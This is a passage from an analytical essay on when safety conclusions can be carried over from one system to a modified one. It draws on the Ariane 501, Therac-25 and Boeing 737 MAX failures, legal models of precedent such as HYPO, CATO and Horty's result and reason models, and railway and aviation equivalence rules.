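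The philosopher John Norton would give up the search for a general scheme. Bartha (2020) explains in *Norton's material theory of analogy* that Norton thinks each analogical inference rests on some local fact about the things compared. For reused software, one promising fact is in Davies and Russell's list of determination rules: "program input determines program output". If engineers move an unchanged program to a new machine, it will do what it did before, as long as it gets the same input.

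### Ariane 501

The guidance software on Ariane 5's first flight, Flight 501, was practically the same as Ariane 4's, but its input was different. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the loss of the rocket to a function that had no purpose in flight. The function aligned each inertial reference unit before launch by finding the direction of gravity and of north while the rocket stood still. Alignment normally takes 45 minutes or more, so on earlier Arianes, engineers let the function run for 50 seconds after the unit entered flight mode. That way they could restart the countdown quickly if it stopped in the last few seconds. They used this feature once, in 1989.

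Ariane 5 had a different launch sequence and did not need the feature. The engineers kept it "for commonality reasons", to keep the two systems alike, and its code destroyed the rocket. The Board presumed they thought it unwise to change software that worked well on Ariane 4.

The designers had also looked for calculations that might cause an error and found seven variables at risk. They protected four. They left three unprotected, because the computer was supposed to use no more than 80% of its capacity and they believed that these three were either physically limited or had a large margin of safety. One of the three was the horizontal bias, the variable related to horizontal velocity. The failure unfolded as follows, with times measured from the command to ignite the main engine:

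1. The rocket lifted off after about 7 seconds, and the alignment function kept running.
2. Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times as fast as Ariane 4, which drove up the horizontal bias.
3. At 36.7 seconds, the software in the backup unit tried to convert the horizontal bias from a 64-bit floating-point number to a 16-bit signed integer, a format that cannot hold a number above 32,767. The value was too large and the conversion caused an error.
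4. The specification required the unit to shut down its processor after any such error, and it did.
5. About 0.05 seconds later, the active unit failed in the same way.
6. The active unit sent diagnostic data to the main computer, which processed them as flight data.
7. The main computer swung the engine nozzles as far as they would go, to correct a deviation that had not happened.
8. The rocket turned more than 20 degrees away from its direction of travel. At about 39 seconds it began to break up, which triggered its self-destruct system.

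The software still gave the same result for the same inputs, and it failed in the same way when investigators later ran it with the trajectory data from the flight. The engineers had mistakenly treated the margin of safety as a property of the software alone, when it also depended on the flight path. Suppose the horizontal bias had reached 10,000 on Ariane 4 (an invented figure). The limit of 32,767 would have seemed ample, at more than three times the highest value. If the bias rises in proportion to horizontal velocity, it would have reached 50,000 on Ariane 5, above the limit.

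The backup unit failed too, because it was identical to the primary unit. Both contained the same design error, and both were exposed to the same conditions within a fraction of a second. Using two identical units protects well against random hardware faults, which seldom affect both at once, and the Ariane 5 Inquiry Board found that the Ariane programme had been designing for faults of that kind.

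The unit's record on Ariane 4 also helped keep the error hidden. The project partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the unit's specification, so the supplier never tested the unit against it. Engineers had planned to use real units in full-flight simulations, but in 1992 they decided to simulate the units instead, partly because they considered the equipment already fully qualified. The Board accepted that their reasons were technically valid, but saw a "definite risk" in assuming that use on Ariane 4 had validated the unit. A ground test with simulated acceleration signals would have revealed the error.

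Most of the critical questions for analogy would not have revealed the error. The claim was true of the source on Ariane 4's flight path, the new rocket had practically the same unit, and no similar system had failed that anyone knew of. Only the question about important differences could have revealed the error, and only if somebody connected the flight path to the variable. If the designers had recorded that the horizontal bias stays small because Ariane 4 gains horizontal speed slowly, a reviewer could have compared that reason with the new trajectory in an afternoon. Bartha wants people to spell out this connection first, and the Board gives similar advice. Its recommendations include identifying all the implicit assumptions in the code and its justification documents about the values of quantities, and checking them against the restrictions on the equipment's use.

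*An analysis of the Ariane 5 flight 501 failure* (1997) disputes the Board's conclusion that poor software engineering caused the failure, and looks for the causes in the engineering of the whole system instead.

### Therac-25

The Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), gave massive overdoses to six people between June 1985 and January 1987 (Leveson and Turner, 1993, *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*). AECL had worked on two earlier machines, the Therac-6 and the Therac-20, with a French company. Both machines could run without their computers, which only added convenience, and both had hardware interlocks that prevented the beam from switching on in an unsafe state. For the Therac-25, AECL adapted the Therac-6 software and reused routines from the Therac-20, but relied on software for many of the checks that interlocks had performed.

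The machine could treat patients with either electrons or X-rays. X-ray treatment needs an electron beam about 100 times stronger, because equipment in its path absorbs much of the energy. A rotating turntable brought the right equipment into place for each mode. The fatal bug appeared when an operator typed "x" for X-rays and then quickly corrected it to "e". The software took about eight seconds to set a series of magnets and was supposed to detect any correction made in that time. But it checked for corrections only while a certain flag was set, and it cleared the flag after the first magnet. If it missed a later correction, the turntable could be in position for electrons while the beam was still at X-ray strength.

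In March 1986 a man went to a cancer centre in Tyler, Texas, for a dose of 180 rads from a Therac-25 radiation therapy machine. Later simulations suggest that he received between 16,500 and 25,000 rads in under a second, and he died five months afterwards. The centre had used the machine for two years and treated more than 500 patients with it. Its operator had learned with practice to edit prescriptions quickly, and editing quickly triggered the fault that caused the overdose. Engineers at AECL, the manufacturer, could not reproduce the fault until the hospital's physicist told them to enter the data faster.

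After the accidents at Tyler, Frank Borger, a physicist at the University of Chicago, found the same bug in the Therac-20. The university trained students on its machine. When a new class began, fuses blew and breakers tripped up to three times a week, and then the problem stopped for months. Borger discovered that the students were triggering the bug by editing the settings in unusual ways. The hardware had kept the beam from turning on each time, so the staff had considered the problem only a nuisance.

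Interlocks can hide a software fault almost completely. Suppose, with invented figures, that the software sets up a dangerous beam in one of every 1,000 treatments, and the interlocks stop 999 of every 1,000 such beams. The old machine then gives one overdose per million treatments, so in 100,000 treatments it would most likely injure nobody. Without interlocks, the same software would injure about 100 people in the same number of treatments.

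Gentner (2025), in *Analogy*, defines an analogy as the same system of relations holding across different sets of elements, whether or not the elements are alike. The two Theracs were nearly the opposite case, because they shared some software but only the older machine had a barrier between the software and the patient.

AECL knew that it had left out interlocks, so asking its engineers about important differences might only have prompted them to say that the software had proved reliable. In their safety analysis of March 1983, they assumed that extensive testing, on a simulator and "under field conditions on teletherapy units", had reduced programming errors, and they excluded any that remained. They put the chance that the computer would select the wrong energy at 10⁻¹¹, without justifying the figure. Yet Leveson points out in *Medical Devices* that safety depended almost entirely on the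 software.

The question most likely to have exposed the fault is whether the safety claim was true of the Therac-20, and the answer depends on how the claim is worded. As far as anyone knew, the Therac-20 did not overdose patients. But the Therac-25 needed a different claim, that the software never set up a dangerous beam, and this was false. To find out, AECL would have had to ask Therac-20 owners how often the protective circuits had tripped, and why. It would also have had to know what it was reusing, and its quality assurance manager was apparently unaware that the new machine contained Therac-20 routines. Leveson and Turner conclude that safety is a quality of the system in which people use the software, not of the software itself. Anyone reusing software from a machine with backups can still make the same mistake. In *The Therac-25*, a 30-year retrospective, Leveson notes that software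 often controls the hardware backups that manufacturers still install.

Asking about failures in similar systems could not have prevented the first overdose, but honest answers might have prevented later ones. AECL learned of an apparent radiation injury in Hamilton, Ontario, in July 1985. It blamed a switch, modified the machines, and claimed to have made them at least 100,000 times safer. In February 1986, after a hospital in Yakima, Washington, reported a suspected overdose, AECL told the hospital that there had apparently been no similar injuries. The physicist at Tyler says that AECL told him much the same after the accident there in March. The Tyler centre put its machine back into service on 7 April, and four days later the machine gave another patient a fatal overdose.

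## What legal models of precedent say about comparing cases

According to Walton, precedent rests on analogy, so judges, too, have to decide which similarities matter when they compare cases. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) notes that the legal scholar Cass Sunstein made the same point about legal cases that Goodman made about things in general.

Since the 1980s, researchers in artificial intelligence and law have tried to write programs that make such comparisons. Legal experts decide which features of a case matter, and the programs work out what follows from them.

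### HYPO and arguments in three steps

Edwina Rissland and Kevin Ashley presented a program called HYPO in 1987, and Ashley developed it in a doctoral thesis. HYPO generated arguments about American trade secrets cases, in which one company (the plaintiff) accuses another (the defendant) of misusing its confidential information. It compared cases along 13 *dimensions*, which are legally relevant aspects of a case that can favour one side more or less strongly. One was the number of outsiders to whom the plaintiff had revealed the secret, and a higher number helped the defendant. Another ranked the plaintiff's security measures on an eight-point scale, from minimal precautions to non-disclosure agreements with employees.

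HYPO produced arguments in three steps. If it began with the plaintiff, they ran like this:

1. The plaintiff cites an earlier case that a plaintiff won.
2. The defendant *distinguishes* that case, by pointing to differences that make the plaintiff's position weaker now, and cites counterexamples, which are similar cases that a defendant won.
3. The plaintiff distinguishes the counterexamples, or cites a case that a plaintiff won despite the same weakness.

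One of Ashley's examples was the dispute between USM and Marson Fastener. HYPO had USM cite *Space Aero v Darling*, which the plaintiff had won. Marson could reply that USM, unlike the plaintiff in *Space Aero*, had disclosed its secrets to outsiders, and could cite *Automated Systems*, which the defendant had won. *Space Aero* shared three dimensions with the USM dispute and *Automated Systems* shared only two, but HYPO did not rank *Space Aero* as the closer match because its three dimensions did not include both of those shared by *Automated Systems*. This rule avoids the counting that made Ariane 5's guidance unit look 98% similar to Ariane 4's.

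Distinguishing a case corresponds to the critical question about important differences, and citing a counterexample corresponds to the one about similar failures, so a safety reviewer could use the same three steps. HYPO is named for its use of hypothetical cases, which a reviewer could also use, for instance by asking how weak the battery would have to be before even the manufacturer would stop relying on the old pump's record.

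### CATO and the importance of a difference

Ashley and Vincent Aleven then built CATO to teach law students how to distinguish cases. It replaced dimensions with 26 *factors*. A factor is either present or absent, and it always favours the same side. For example, "the defendant deceived the plaintiff" favours the plaintiff, and "competitors could work out the secret by taking the product apart" favours the defendant.

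CATO also arranged its factors in a hierarchy, with more abstract factors above the specific ones and legal issues at the top. The hierarchy helped students judge how much a difference between cases mattered. For example, the defendant in an earlier case may have bribed an employee to get the secret, while the defendant in the new case bribed nobody but lied to the plaintiff. The plaintiff can *downplay* this difference, because bribery and deception both belong under the abstract factor "questionable means". If the defendant in the new case had used no questionable means, the plaintiff could not make this argument, and the defendant could *emphasise* the difference.

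Manufacturers downplay differences in the same way when they replace one safety feature with another. The Therac-25 used software checks in place of many of the Therac-20's hardware interlocks. The two machines look alike if the checks and interlocks are both grouped under a heading such as "protection against an unsafe beam". The substitution was deadly because the software checks did not work as well as the interlocks, and a hierarchy of yes-or-no factors cannot record how well each feature works. A manufacturer that downplays a difference should therefore have to show that the substitute works at least as well as the original.

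Wyner, Bench-Capon and Atkinson rewrote the reasoning in CATO and HYPO as argumentation schemes. In their version, an opponent can undercut an argument by accepting its premises but denying that they support the conclusion. Many of the critical questions about analogy lead to this kind of attack.

### When an earlier decision binds

HYPO and CATO produce arguments for both sides but do not establish whether earlier decisions leave a court or regulator any choice. In 2011, the philosopher John Horty proposed two ways to work this out, the *result model* and the *reason model*. *The logic of precedent* (Horty, 2025) develops the theory at book length.

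Suppose a regulator has accepted a source system, S. Let Pro(S) be the set of factors that favoured accepting it and Con(S) the set of factors that counted against. On the result model, the regulator must also accept a target system, T, if

Pro(S) ⊆ Pro(T) and Con(T) ⊆ Con(S)

For a precedent to apply, the new case must have every favourable factor that the earlier case had, and no unfavourable factor that the earlier case lacked. *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* (2025) describes this as a fortiori reasoning, because every difference between the two cases makes the new one at least as strong as the old.

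The reason model also uses the grounds that the regulator gave for its decision. Let Reason(S) be the favourable factors on which it said it relied, which may be only some of those in Pro(S). The regulator must accept T if

Reason(S) ⊆ Pro(T) and Con(T) ⊆ Con(S)

Under the reason model, T may lack a favourable factor that S had, as long as the regulator did not rely on it. The regulator's decision on S therefore binds in every case where it would bind under the result model, and often in others. *Modelling and Explaining Legal Case-based Reasoners through Classifiers* (2022) treats the result model as a special case of the reason model, in which the stated reason includes every favourable factor.

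*Distinguishing and Reinterpreting in the Reason Model of Precedent* (Mullins, 2026) explains the reason model as a ranking of sets of factors. A regulator that accepts S for Reason(S) has ranked that reason above all of S's unfavourable factors combined. Its decisions are inconsistent if they rank each of two sets of factors above the other. A precedent binds when any contrary decision would create such an inconsistency. If the earlier decisions are consistent with one another, this test gives the same answers as the simpler one with Reason(S).

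If a precedent is not binding, the regulator may still accept the new system, but it can't cite the earlier decision as having settled the matter.

### Four software releases

Suppose a regulator has accepted release A of a control program. Three factors favoured the release: it ran on the same hardware as its predecessor (p1), it had passed its regression tests (p2), and it had two years of service abroad (p3). One factor counted against it: the developer had built it with a new compiler (c1), the tool that turns source code into a runnable program. The regulator wrote that it accepted A because of p1 and p2. The developer now submits three more releases.

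| Release | Factors for | Factors against | Result model | Reason model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | p1, p2, p3 | c1 | Already accepted | Already accepted, for p1 and p2 |
| B | p1, p2, p3 | None | Must accept | Must accept |
| C | p1, p2 | c1 | Free to decide | Must accept |
| D | p1, p2 | c1, c2 | Free to decide | Free to decide |

Release B has all of A's advantages and was compiled with the old, trusted compiler, so the regulator cannot consistently refuse it under either model of precedent.

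Release C has no service history (p3). Under the result model, the decision to accept A does not bind the regulator, because A had p3 and C lacks it. Under the reason model it does, because the regulator did not rely on p3 when it accepted A. If the regulator refused C because of the new compiler (c1), it would be ranking c1 above p1 and p2 together, which reverses the ranking it made in accepting A.

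Release D also takes readings from a new sensor (c2), a disadvantage A did not have, so the regulator may refuse D under either model. Under the reason model, though, if it refuses, it must cite the sensor, because refusing D for the compiler alone would contradict its decision on A.

The wording of the refusal affects later releases. If the regulator cites only the sensor when it refuses D, it must also refuse a release with p1, p2 and the new sensor, even if the developer has gone back to the old compiler. If it cites the sensor and the compiler together, it can still accept that release.

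Release C shows a practical difference between the models. A new release almost never has a service history, so the result model will hardly ever bind if a service history counted in the source's favour. The reason model will bind if the regulator left that history out of its reasons, and the regulator may have done so only because p1 and p2 seemed enough to mention.

### What a missing factor means

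The answer for release C also depends on how we describe its lack of service. The table simply leaves out p3, but the regulator could instead count "no service history" as an unfavourable factor, c3. Release A did not have c3, so the reason model would no longer bind the regulator, even though only the description of C has changed. The result model gives the same answer either way.

Mullins doubts that this device always works. In a trade secrets case, it helps the plaintiff if the defendant bribed one of the plaintiff's employees, but the absence of a bribe does not help the defendant. So somebody has to decide, for each factor, whether its absence counts for the other side.

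Comparing cases is also difficult when information is missing. Mullins asks whether a court that doesn't know if an animal was on a leash should conclude that it was not. Logicians call treating whatever is not recorded as false the *closed-world assumption*. In a safety argument, this assumption is safe for favourable factors, because a release with no record of regression tests gets no credit for passing them. It is unsafe for unfavourable factors, because a release whose developer never looked for timing faults would count as having none. A safety regulator should therefore assume that unknown favourable factors are absent and unknown unfavourable ones are present.

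### Rereading the reasons for an approval

A regulator uneasy about release C could also say that its approval of A, properly understood, had depended on the two years of service. The reason for accepting A would then be p1, p2 and p3, and C would no longer qualify.

Courts sometimes avoid a precedent by reading it narrowly. Mullins gives the example of common employment, an English doctrine under which employers were not liable when one employee injured another. Before the doctrine was abolished, the House of Lords avoided it by reading the earlier cases as applying only where the two employees were engaged in the same activity. Mullins calls this "restrictive reinterpretation" and proves that if courts could reread every precedent as narrowly as its facts allow, the reason model would become identical to the result model, and the reasons courts had given would make no difference.

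Horty regards such rereading as overruling in disguise. Mullins considers it a limited kind of overruling, because the later court keeps the outcome and can add only factors that were present in the earlier case. Rereading a precedent still removes a ranking of reasons, whereas distinguishing it only adds a new ranking to the existing ones.

Rereading gets harder to justify as decisions accumulate. Suppose the regulator has also accepted a release with no service history but with an independent audit (p4), again on the basis of p1 and p2. To refuse C, the regulator would have to say that one approval really depended on the service history and the other on the audit. Mullins thinks a court could do this but would look unprincipled.

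A safety regulator may be right to reread an earlier approval. After the Ariane 5 inquiry, nobody should have kept reading the guidance unit's qualification as covering any flight path. Mullins's rule would be too strict here, because it would let a regulator add the flight path to its reasons only if somebody had recorded it as a factor. But a regulator that rereads an approval because of new evidence should say what the evidence is, so that developers can tell the change isn't arbitrary.

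### Settling one issue at a time

Release D avoids the precedent because of a single new factor, and a distinguishing factor can nearly always be found. CATO's 26 factors allow 2²⁶, or about 67 million, different descriptions of a case. *Using Issues to Explain Legal Decisions* (2021) argues that this makes it "all too easy" to avoid a precedent under the result model by pointing to some distinguishing factor, and finds that the reason model only partly solves the problem.

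The paper's remedy is to apply precedents to one issue at a time. In its hierarchy, no question depends on more than five items directly below it, so at most 2⁵, or 32, precedents would settle any one question. Fewer than 150 would settle the whole hierarchy, even under the result model.

The scheme for safety claims likewise treats each claim separately. The new sensor in release D is a good reason to reopen the claim that the program responds correctly to the sensor's readings. But the sensor may not affect the claim that the program restarts safely after a power cut, so release A may still be a binding precedent for that claim.

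Dividing a case into issues can also hide how well a system meets a requirement. One system may meet it easily and another only just, but both will get the answer "yes". Some recent models of precedent therefore grade the answers to intermediate questions, as HYPO graded the facts.

### Graded comparisons

"Two years' service" is a point on a scale, and a release with 23 months of service hardly differs from one with 24. The result model extends easily to such scales, called dimensions. T must score at least as well as S on every dimension, where a better score is one that favours acceptance more. If A had 24 months of service and passed 99.8% of its tests, a release with 23 months and a perfect test score would not qualify.

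The reason model can be more flexible, because a regulator can state what would have been enough. Suppose the regulator accepted A and said that 12 months and 99.5% would have been enough. It must then accept a release with 18 months and 99.6%, even though that release is worse than A on both dimensions.

Horty's first reason model with dimensions gave the same results as his result model, and he later revised it. Other theorists disagree about how much a model should assume. Adam Rigoni gives each dimension a switching point, the value or range of values where it stops favouring one side and starts favouring the other. For example, service of 18 months or more might favour acceptance, and six months or less refusal. Henry Prakken objects that it is often hard to say in general which side a particular value favours, whereas nearly everyone can agree that more service is better than less.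 His alternative model requires only the direction in which a dimension increasingly favours each side.

Prakken acknowledges that his model's simplicity has a drawback. If the stated reason leaves out a dimension, later decision-makers can't use that dimension to distinguish the precedent. A regulator that had accepted A because "12 months of service is enough" would have to accept a release with 18 months of service that failed a third of its tests. A court may be able to accept such results, but a safety regulator should not, so an approval meant to serve as a precedent needs to include a limit for every dimension that affects the claim.

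### When the scores are mixed

Comparing cases on every dimension often doesn't determine how the new case must be decided. For example, an old pump's alarm might fail to sound once in 10,000 alarms and take two seconds to start, while a new pump's alarm fails once in 50,000 but takes four seconds. Neither pump is at least as good as the other on both reliability and speed, so under the result model, accepting either one first leaves the regulator free to accept or reject the other.

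The problem grows quickly with the number of dimensions. If T is equally likely to be better or worse than S on each of n independent dimensions, the chance that it is better on all of them is 1/2ⁿ, which is one in eight for three dimensions and one in 1,024 for ten. In practice, scores tend to rise and fall together, which makes it more likely that one system is better on every dimension, but mixed results are still common, as in a comparison of Anthropic's AI models Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Mythos Preview.

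A regulator could make any two pumps comparable by combining their scores into a weighted total, but it would have to decide how many missed alarms count as much as one second of delay. That depends on what happens to patients during the delay, which the scores don't measure. A single earlier decision helps only a little. If the regulator once accepted a four-second alarm that failed once in 50,000 times, it has implicitly accepted any alarm that is at least as fast and as reliable, but not a five-second alarm that fails once in a million times.

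Some models always produce an outcome. *Argumentative Reasoning with Language Models on Non-factorized Case Bases* (2025) describes one in which researchers choose a default outcome and earlier cases then override it. For a safety regulator, the natural default is to withhold acceptance until there is more evidence. If the scores are mixed, that evidence should be about the trade-off, for example a trial of how patients fare when the alarm takes four seconds.

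### Whether consistency can make a system safe

All these models check whether decisions agree with one another, but decisions that agree can still be wrong, as the case of pump P showed. Larson (2019), in *Law's Enterprise*, observes that courts value precedent partly because it makes the law predictable, and that this raises the question of how many bad decisions people should tolerate so that they can plan their lives. Horty's *Constraint and Freedom in the Common Law* describes courts as gradually building a shared ranking of reasons, and justifies the practice as a form of social coordination. On this view, courts partly create the ranking by deciding cases, whereas a regulator's decision cannot make it true that good tests make up for a new compiler.

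The result model can still be useful for safety, because under certain conditions a true safety claim about one system carries over to the next. Suppose that a system's risk depends only on the listed factors, that no favourable factor ever increases it, and that no unfavourable factor ever reduces it. If T passes the result model's test, we can turn S into T by adding favourable factors and removing unfavourable ones. None of these steps increases the risk, so T is at most as risky as S, and is safe enough if S was.

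The reason model gives no such guarantee, even under the same conditions. Getting from A to C means taking away a favourable factor, p3. Suppose, with invented figures, that the regulator tolerates a 1 in 500 chance of a serious undiscovered fault. With two years of successful service, the chance for A is 1 in 1,000. Without them, the chance for C is 1 in 200. Accepting A was correct, but the stated reason was not good enough, and the reason model still obliges the regulator to accept C. (The service did not make A's code any better. It gave the regulator grounds for confidence that it lacks for C.)

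So the result model is better for reusing a safety conclusion. The reason model suits policy questions, such as what sort of evidence developers must submit, where the regulator's reasons are meant to set a rule. A regulator could use the reason model for safety claims only with separate evidence that the factors in its stated reason were enough by themselves.

CATO's assumption that a factor always favours the same side can fail too. Reusing a proven guidance unit would normally count in a rocket's favour, but on Ariane 5 it counted against it. Engineers who borrow this assumption need to look for combinations of factors in which it fails.

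Consistency checks are also useful when they fail. *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* gives an example in which one case is stronger for the plaintiff than another on every listed factor, yet the court decides the stronger case for the defendant. If two offices of a safety regulator made such a pair of decisions, it would be worth finding out whether one office was mistaken or the offices had noticed something missing from the list.

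### Factors that nobody listed

Like a determination rule, the guarantee fails if the list is incomplete. Even in a small area of law, the list grew as researchers analysed more cases. HYPO had 13 dimensions for 33 cases. When Aleven and Ashley analysed 148 cases for CATO, they needed factors that did not correspond to any of HYPO's dimensions, mostly about how a defendant had obtained the information. Safety engineers have less reason than lawyers to think their list is complete, because a court hears from an opponent who is paid to find the missing factor, while a manufacturer may have no such opponent.

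Every safety argument has this weakness, and a written list at least lets other people notice what is missing, but the regulator still needs a rule for what to do in the meantime. A stronger remedy is to add another unfavourable factor to the list, "contains a change that nobody has assessed". The developer can remove it only by going through all the known changes and showing that each is harmless or already covered by another factor. Until then, no precedent without that factor will be binding. This does not reveal changes that the developer has failed to notice, but it prevents known changes from being ignored just because no other factor covers them.

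### When an approval turns out to be wrong

When a court overrules a precedent, that case no longer binds later courts. Mullins notes that formal models usually also drop every ranking derived from that case alone. Removing the case and those rankings isn't enough for a safety regulator.

Suppose the regulator accepted release C because the reason model required it to, then learned that the new compiler had introduced a dangerous fault in A and withdrew its approval of A. Its approval of C still stands as a separate decision, which also ranks p1 and p2 above c1. The regulator must therefore accept the next release with the same hardware, good tests and the new compiler, as if it had never withdrawn its approval of A. Under the result model, the position is even worse than before, because A could bind only in favour of releases with two years of service, while C, which had no service history,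 also binds in favour of releases that have none.

The regulator therefore needs to record which approvals relied on which. Mullins suggests, for a different purpose, that models could store whether a court followed or distinguished earlier cases. With this record, a regulator that withdrew A could suspend C as a precedent at once and then check whether C was safe on other evidence. It should also record why it withdrew A. If the fault was in the compiler, every release built with that compiler needs checking, including those that never cited A. If the only problem was that the developer had invented A's service record, C may be unaffected, because it never claimed to have one.

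## Equivalence rules for trains, aircraft and medical devices

In models of precedent from the field of artificial intelligence and law, experts have to list the factors that matter. Regulators of trains, aircraft and medical devices have had to write such lists because many of the products they review are modified versions of ones already in use. Each of their rules amounts to a set of critical questions for the applicant. The rules differ most in how much anyone has to know about the earlier product.

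### Railways and the reference system

French railway engineers follow a principle called GAMAB, short for *globalement au moins aussi bon*, or "globally at least as good". The version in the European railway standard EN 50126 requires the overall risk of a new guided transport system to be no higher than that of any equivalent existing system.

The word "globally" means that the total counts, so a new system can be worse in one respect if it is better in another. Suppose, with invented figures, that an old metro line has two deaths a year at platform edges and one in collisions. A new line with platform doors and cheaper signals has no deaths at the edges and two in collisions. It passes because total deaths fall from three to two, even though collision deaths double. The result model of precedent would leave a regulator free to refuse this line, because it is worse on one dimension. GAMAB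 decides the case by total deaths, which works only if engineers can estimate the totals for both lines.

EU law works hazard by hazard. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) No 402/2013* (2013), a company that makes a significant change to a railway can show that a risk is acceptable in three ways. It can follow a recognised code of practice, compare the new system with a similar one, or estimate the risk explicitly. An independent body assesses the work but may not dictate which method the company uses. If the company chooses comparison, it needs a "reference system" that meets four conditions:

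1. *Record.* Experience in service has shown that it is acceptably safe, and the country making the change would still approve it.
2. *Functions and interfaces.* These are similar to those of the new system.
3. *Operation.* People use it under similar operational conditions.
4. *Environment.* It works under similar environmental conditions.

The condition about the record corresponds to the source premise in the scheme for safety claims, and it requires more than a past approval. A signalling system that a regulator accepted in 1970 but would reject today can't serve as a reference, however long it has run. The other three conditions require the systems and their surroundings to be similar. Ariane 5's guidance unit should have failed the condition on operation, because the new rocket flew a different path. But the regulation doesn't define "similar", and an engineer could have argued that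 both units guided a rocket from the same launch site towards orbit.

If a reference system meets the conditions, the company may treat the risks from the hazards it covers as acceptable. Where the new system deviates from the reference, the company must show that the new system is at least as safe, or add safety measures for the deviations.

The regulation also lets a company that relies on a reference system do less work to identify hazards. The company need only check that the reference is relevant and list the new system's deviations from it. But it can list a deviation without noticing the hazard it creates. A company replacing diesel trains with quiet electric ones would certainly list the motors, but it might count the lower noise as an improvement, even though track workers who had always listened for trains would be in more danger. The regulation does require a competent team to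 look for all reasonably foreseeable hazards, including those at the system's interfaces, but a company that thinks mainly in terms of deviations from a safe system may not look very hard.

This applies only to significant changes. If no national rule determines whether a change is significant, the company decides, taking into account earlier safety-related changes to the same part of the railway. If it decides the change is not significant, it only has to keep documents that justify the decision. The regulation took effect in May 2015, and Britain kept a version of it after leaving the EU.

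### The changed product rule for aircraft

Aviation regulators compare a changed aircraft with a set of regulations, not directly with the older aircraft. When the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves a design, it issues a type certificate, which incorporates the regulations the design had to meet, known as its certification basis. A manufacturer that wants to sell a derivative of the design can apply to change the certificate, and the FAA must then decide which edition of the regulations applies.

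An old text of the FAA's *Designation of applicable regulations* generally let manufacturers choose between the regulations in the original certificate and the current ones. By 2000, according to the FAA's *Type Certification Procedures for Changed Products*, companies were producing fewer completely new designs and more products with multiple changes to approved ones. An aircraft could therefore differ greatly from its original design while still meeting only the original standards.

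The FAA reversed the presumption that year. In the eCFR, the US government's online copy of its regulations, the text as of August 2026 requires the applicant to show that "the change and areas affected by the change" meet the requirements in force on the date of application. Exceptions let a manufacturer keep older ones. The FAA's decision depends on four questions:

1. *Is the change so extensive that the FAA would need to investigate nearly the whole aircraft again?* If so, the manufacturer needs a new type certificate, under the FAA's *Changes requiring a new type certificate*.
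2. *Is the change significant?* If not, the manufacturer may use earlier requirements. A copy of the rule on the aviation website RisingUp gives two tests that make a change significant automatically: the aircraft no longer has the same general configuration or principles of construction, or the assumptions behind the original certification no longer hold.
3. *Which areas does the change affect?* The rest can keep the original basis.
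4. *Would the newer requirement add materially to safety in an affected area, and is it practical?* If the answer to either part is no, the older requirement can stand.

The FAA used to require manufacturers to show that the "changed product" complied. Its *Type Certification Procedures for Changed Products* (2012) narrowed this requirement to the change and the areas it affects. The FAA's detailed guidance dates from 2016 and is harmonised with that of regulators in Europe, Canada and Brazil.

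When the FAA lets a derivative aircraft keep an old certification basis, it is following precedent more than arguing from analogy. It accepts an unchanged door because it accepted that door before, even if it would require a better one in a new design. A railway company could not use such a door as a reference system, because the door would no longer qualify for approval. The aircraft rule is stricter in another way, since a derivative has to meet actual standards and can't pass merely by being no worse than a bad predecessor.

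The test about assumptions is the most useful of these for safety, because it can catch a change that looks small on a drawing. But the FAA can apply it only if somebody has recorded the assumptions and remembers to compare them with the new design. The first question and the decision about which areas a change affects leave more to judgement.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The FAA certified the first Boeing 737 in 1967. In March 2017 it certified the 737 MAX 8 as an amendment to the same type certificate. A MAX flown by Lion Air crashed off Indonesia in October 2018, and another crashed in Ethiopia in March 2019. The two accidents killed 346 people.

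The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and Boeing mounted them higher and further forward. This changed how the aircraft handled at a high angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. Boeing added software called MCAS, which responded to a high angle of attack by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. On both flights the sensor in use gave a false high reading, and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down.

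The FAA asked a panel of experts from NASA, the FAA itself and nine other aviation authorities to review the certification. The panel's report, the Joint Authorities Technical Review (2019), found that nobody had evaluated MCAS as a complete and integrated function in the documents that Boeing submitted. Information about it was scattered across many of them. During development, Boeing had also extended MCAS from high speeds, where it could move the stabiliser by up to 0.6 degrees, to low speeds, where it could move it by up to 2.5 degrees. In a 2021 agreement with US prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA group responsible for pilot training about this extension. The group left MCAS out of its report on training, and airlines' manuals did not explain it.

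Boeing also had a reason to make the change look small. *The Design, Development and Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, 2020) reports that Boeing employees worried that describing MCAS as a new function would mean more certification work and more training. They proposed to present it as an addition to the speed trim system that earlier 737s already had, which CATO's designers would have called downplaying a difference.

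Boeing assumed in its safety assessment that if MCAS activated by mistake, pilots would recognise the problem within seconds and counter it with the controls, or by switching off the electric motor that moved the stabiliser. It therefore rated the hazard in normal flight as "major", well below "catastrophic", and that rating did not rule out dependence on a single sensor. *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (US National Transportation Safety Board, 2019) describes how Boeing tested the assumption. In a simulator, engineers moved the stabiliser as MCAS would and watched how pilots responded, but they did not simulate the false sensor reading that would make MCAS do this in a real aircraft. The crews who crashed had to deal with MCAS while the false reading also shook the control column to warn of a stall and set off warnings that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed.

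The effect on the risk can be large. Suppose, with invented figures, that the sensor fails once in 100,000 flights, and that a crew facing only an unwanted stabiliser movement fails to recover one time in 1,000. The aircraft then crashes from this cause once in 100 million flights. If the other warnings raise the crew's chance of failure to one in five, and the sensor and software are no less reliable than before, the aircraft crashes once in 500,000 flights, 200 times as often.

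People also misjudged how pilots would cope because they relied on experience with older 737s. On those aircraft, pulling back on the control column stopped the stabiliser from moving the nose further down. MCAS had to bypass this feature to work, so pulling back, as pilots had learned to do on earlier models, no longer stopped the stabiliser.

If engineers had traced one false sensor reading through the whole aircraft, they would have seen that it set off MCAS, confused the crew and made a familiar remedy useless, all within a few seconds. Separate assessments of the engines, software, warnings and training could not show this, because the people assessing each part assumed that another part would handle the problem. The Joint Authorities Technical Review recommended that regulators change the rule so that they assess how every modification affects the whole aircraft. This is demanding because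 the rule's savings come largely from not reassessing the whole aircraft.

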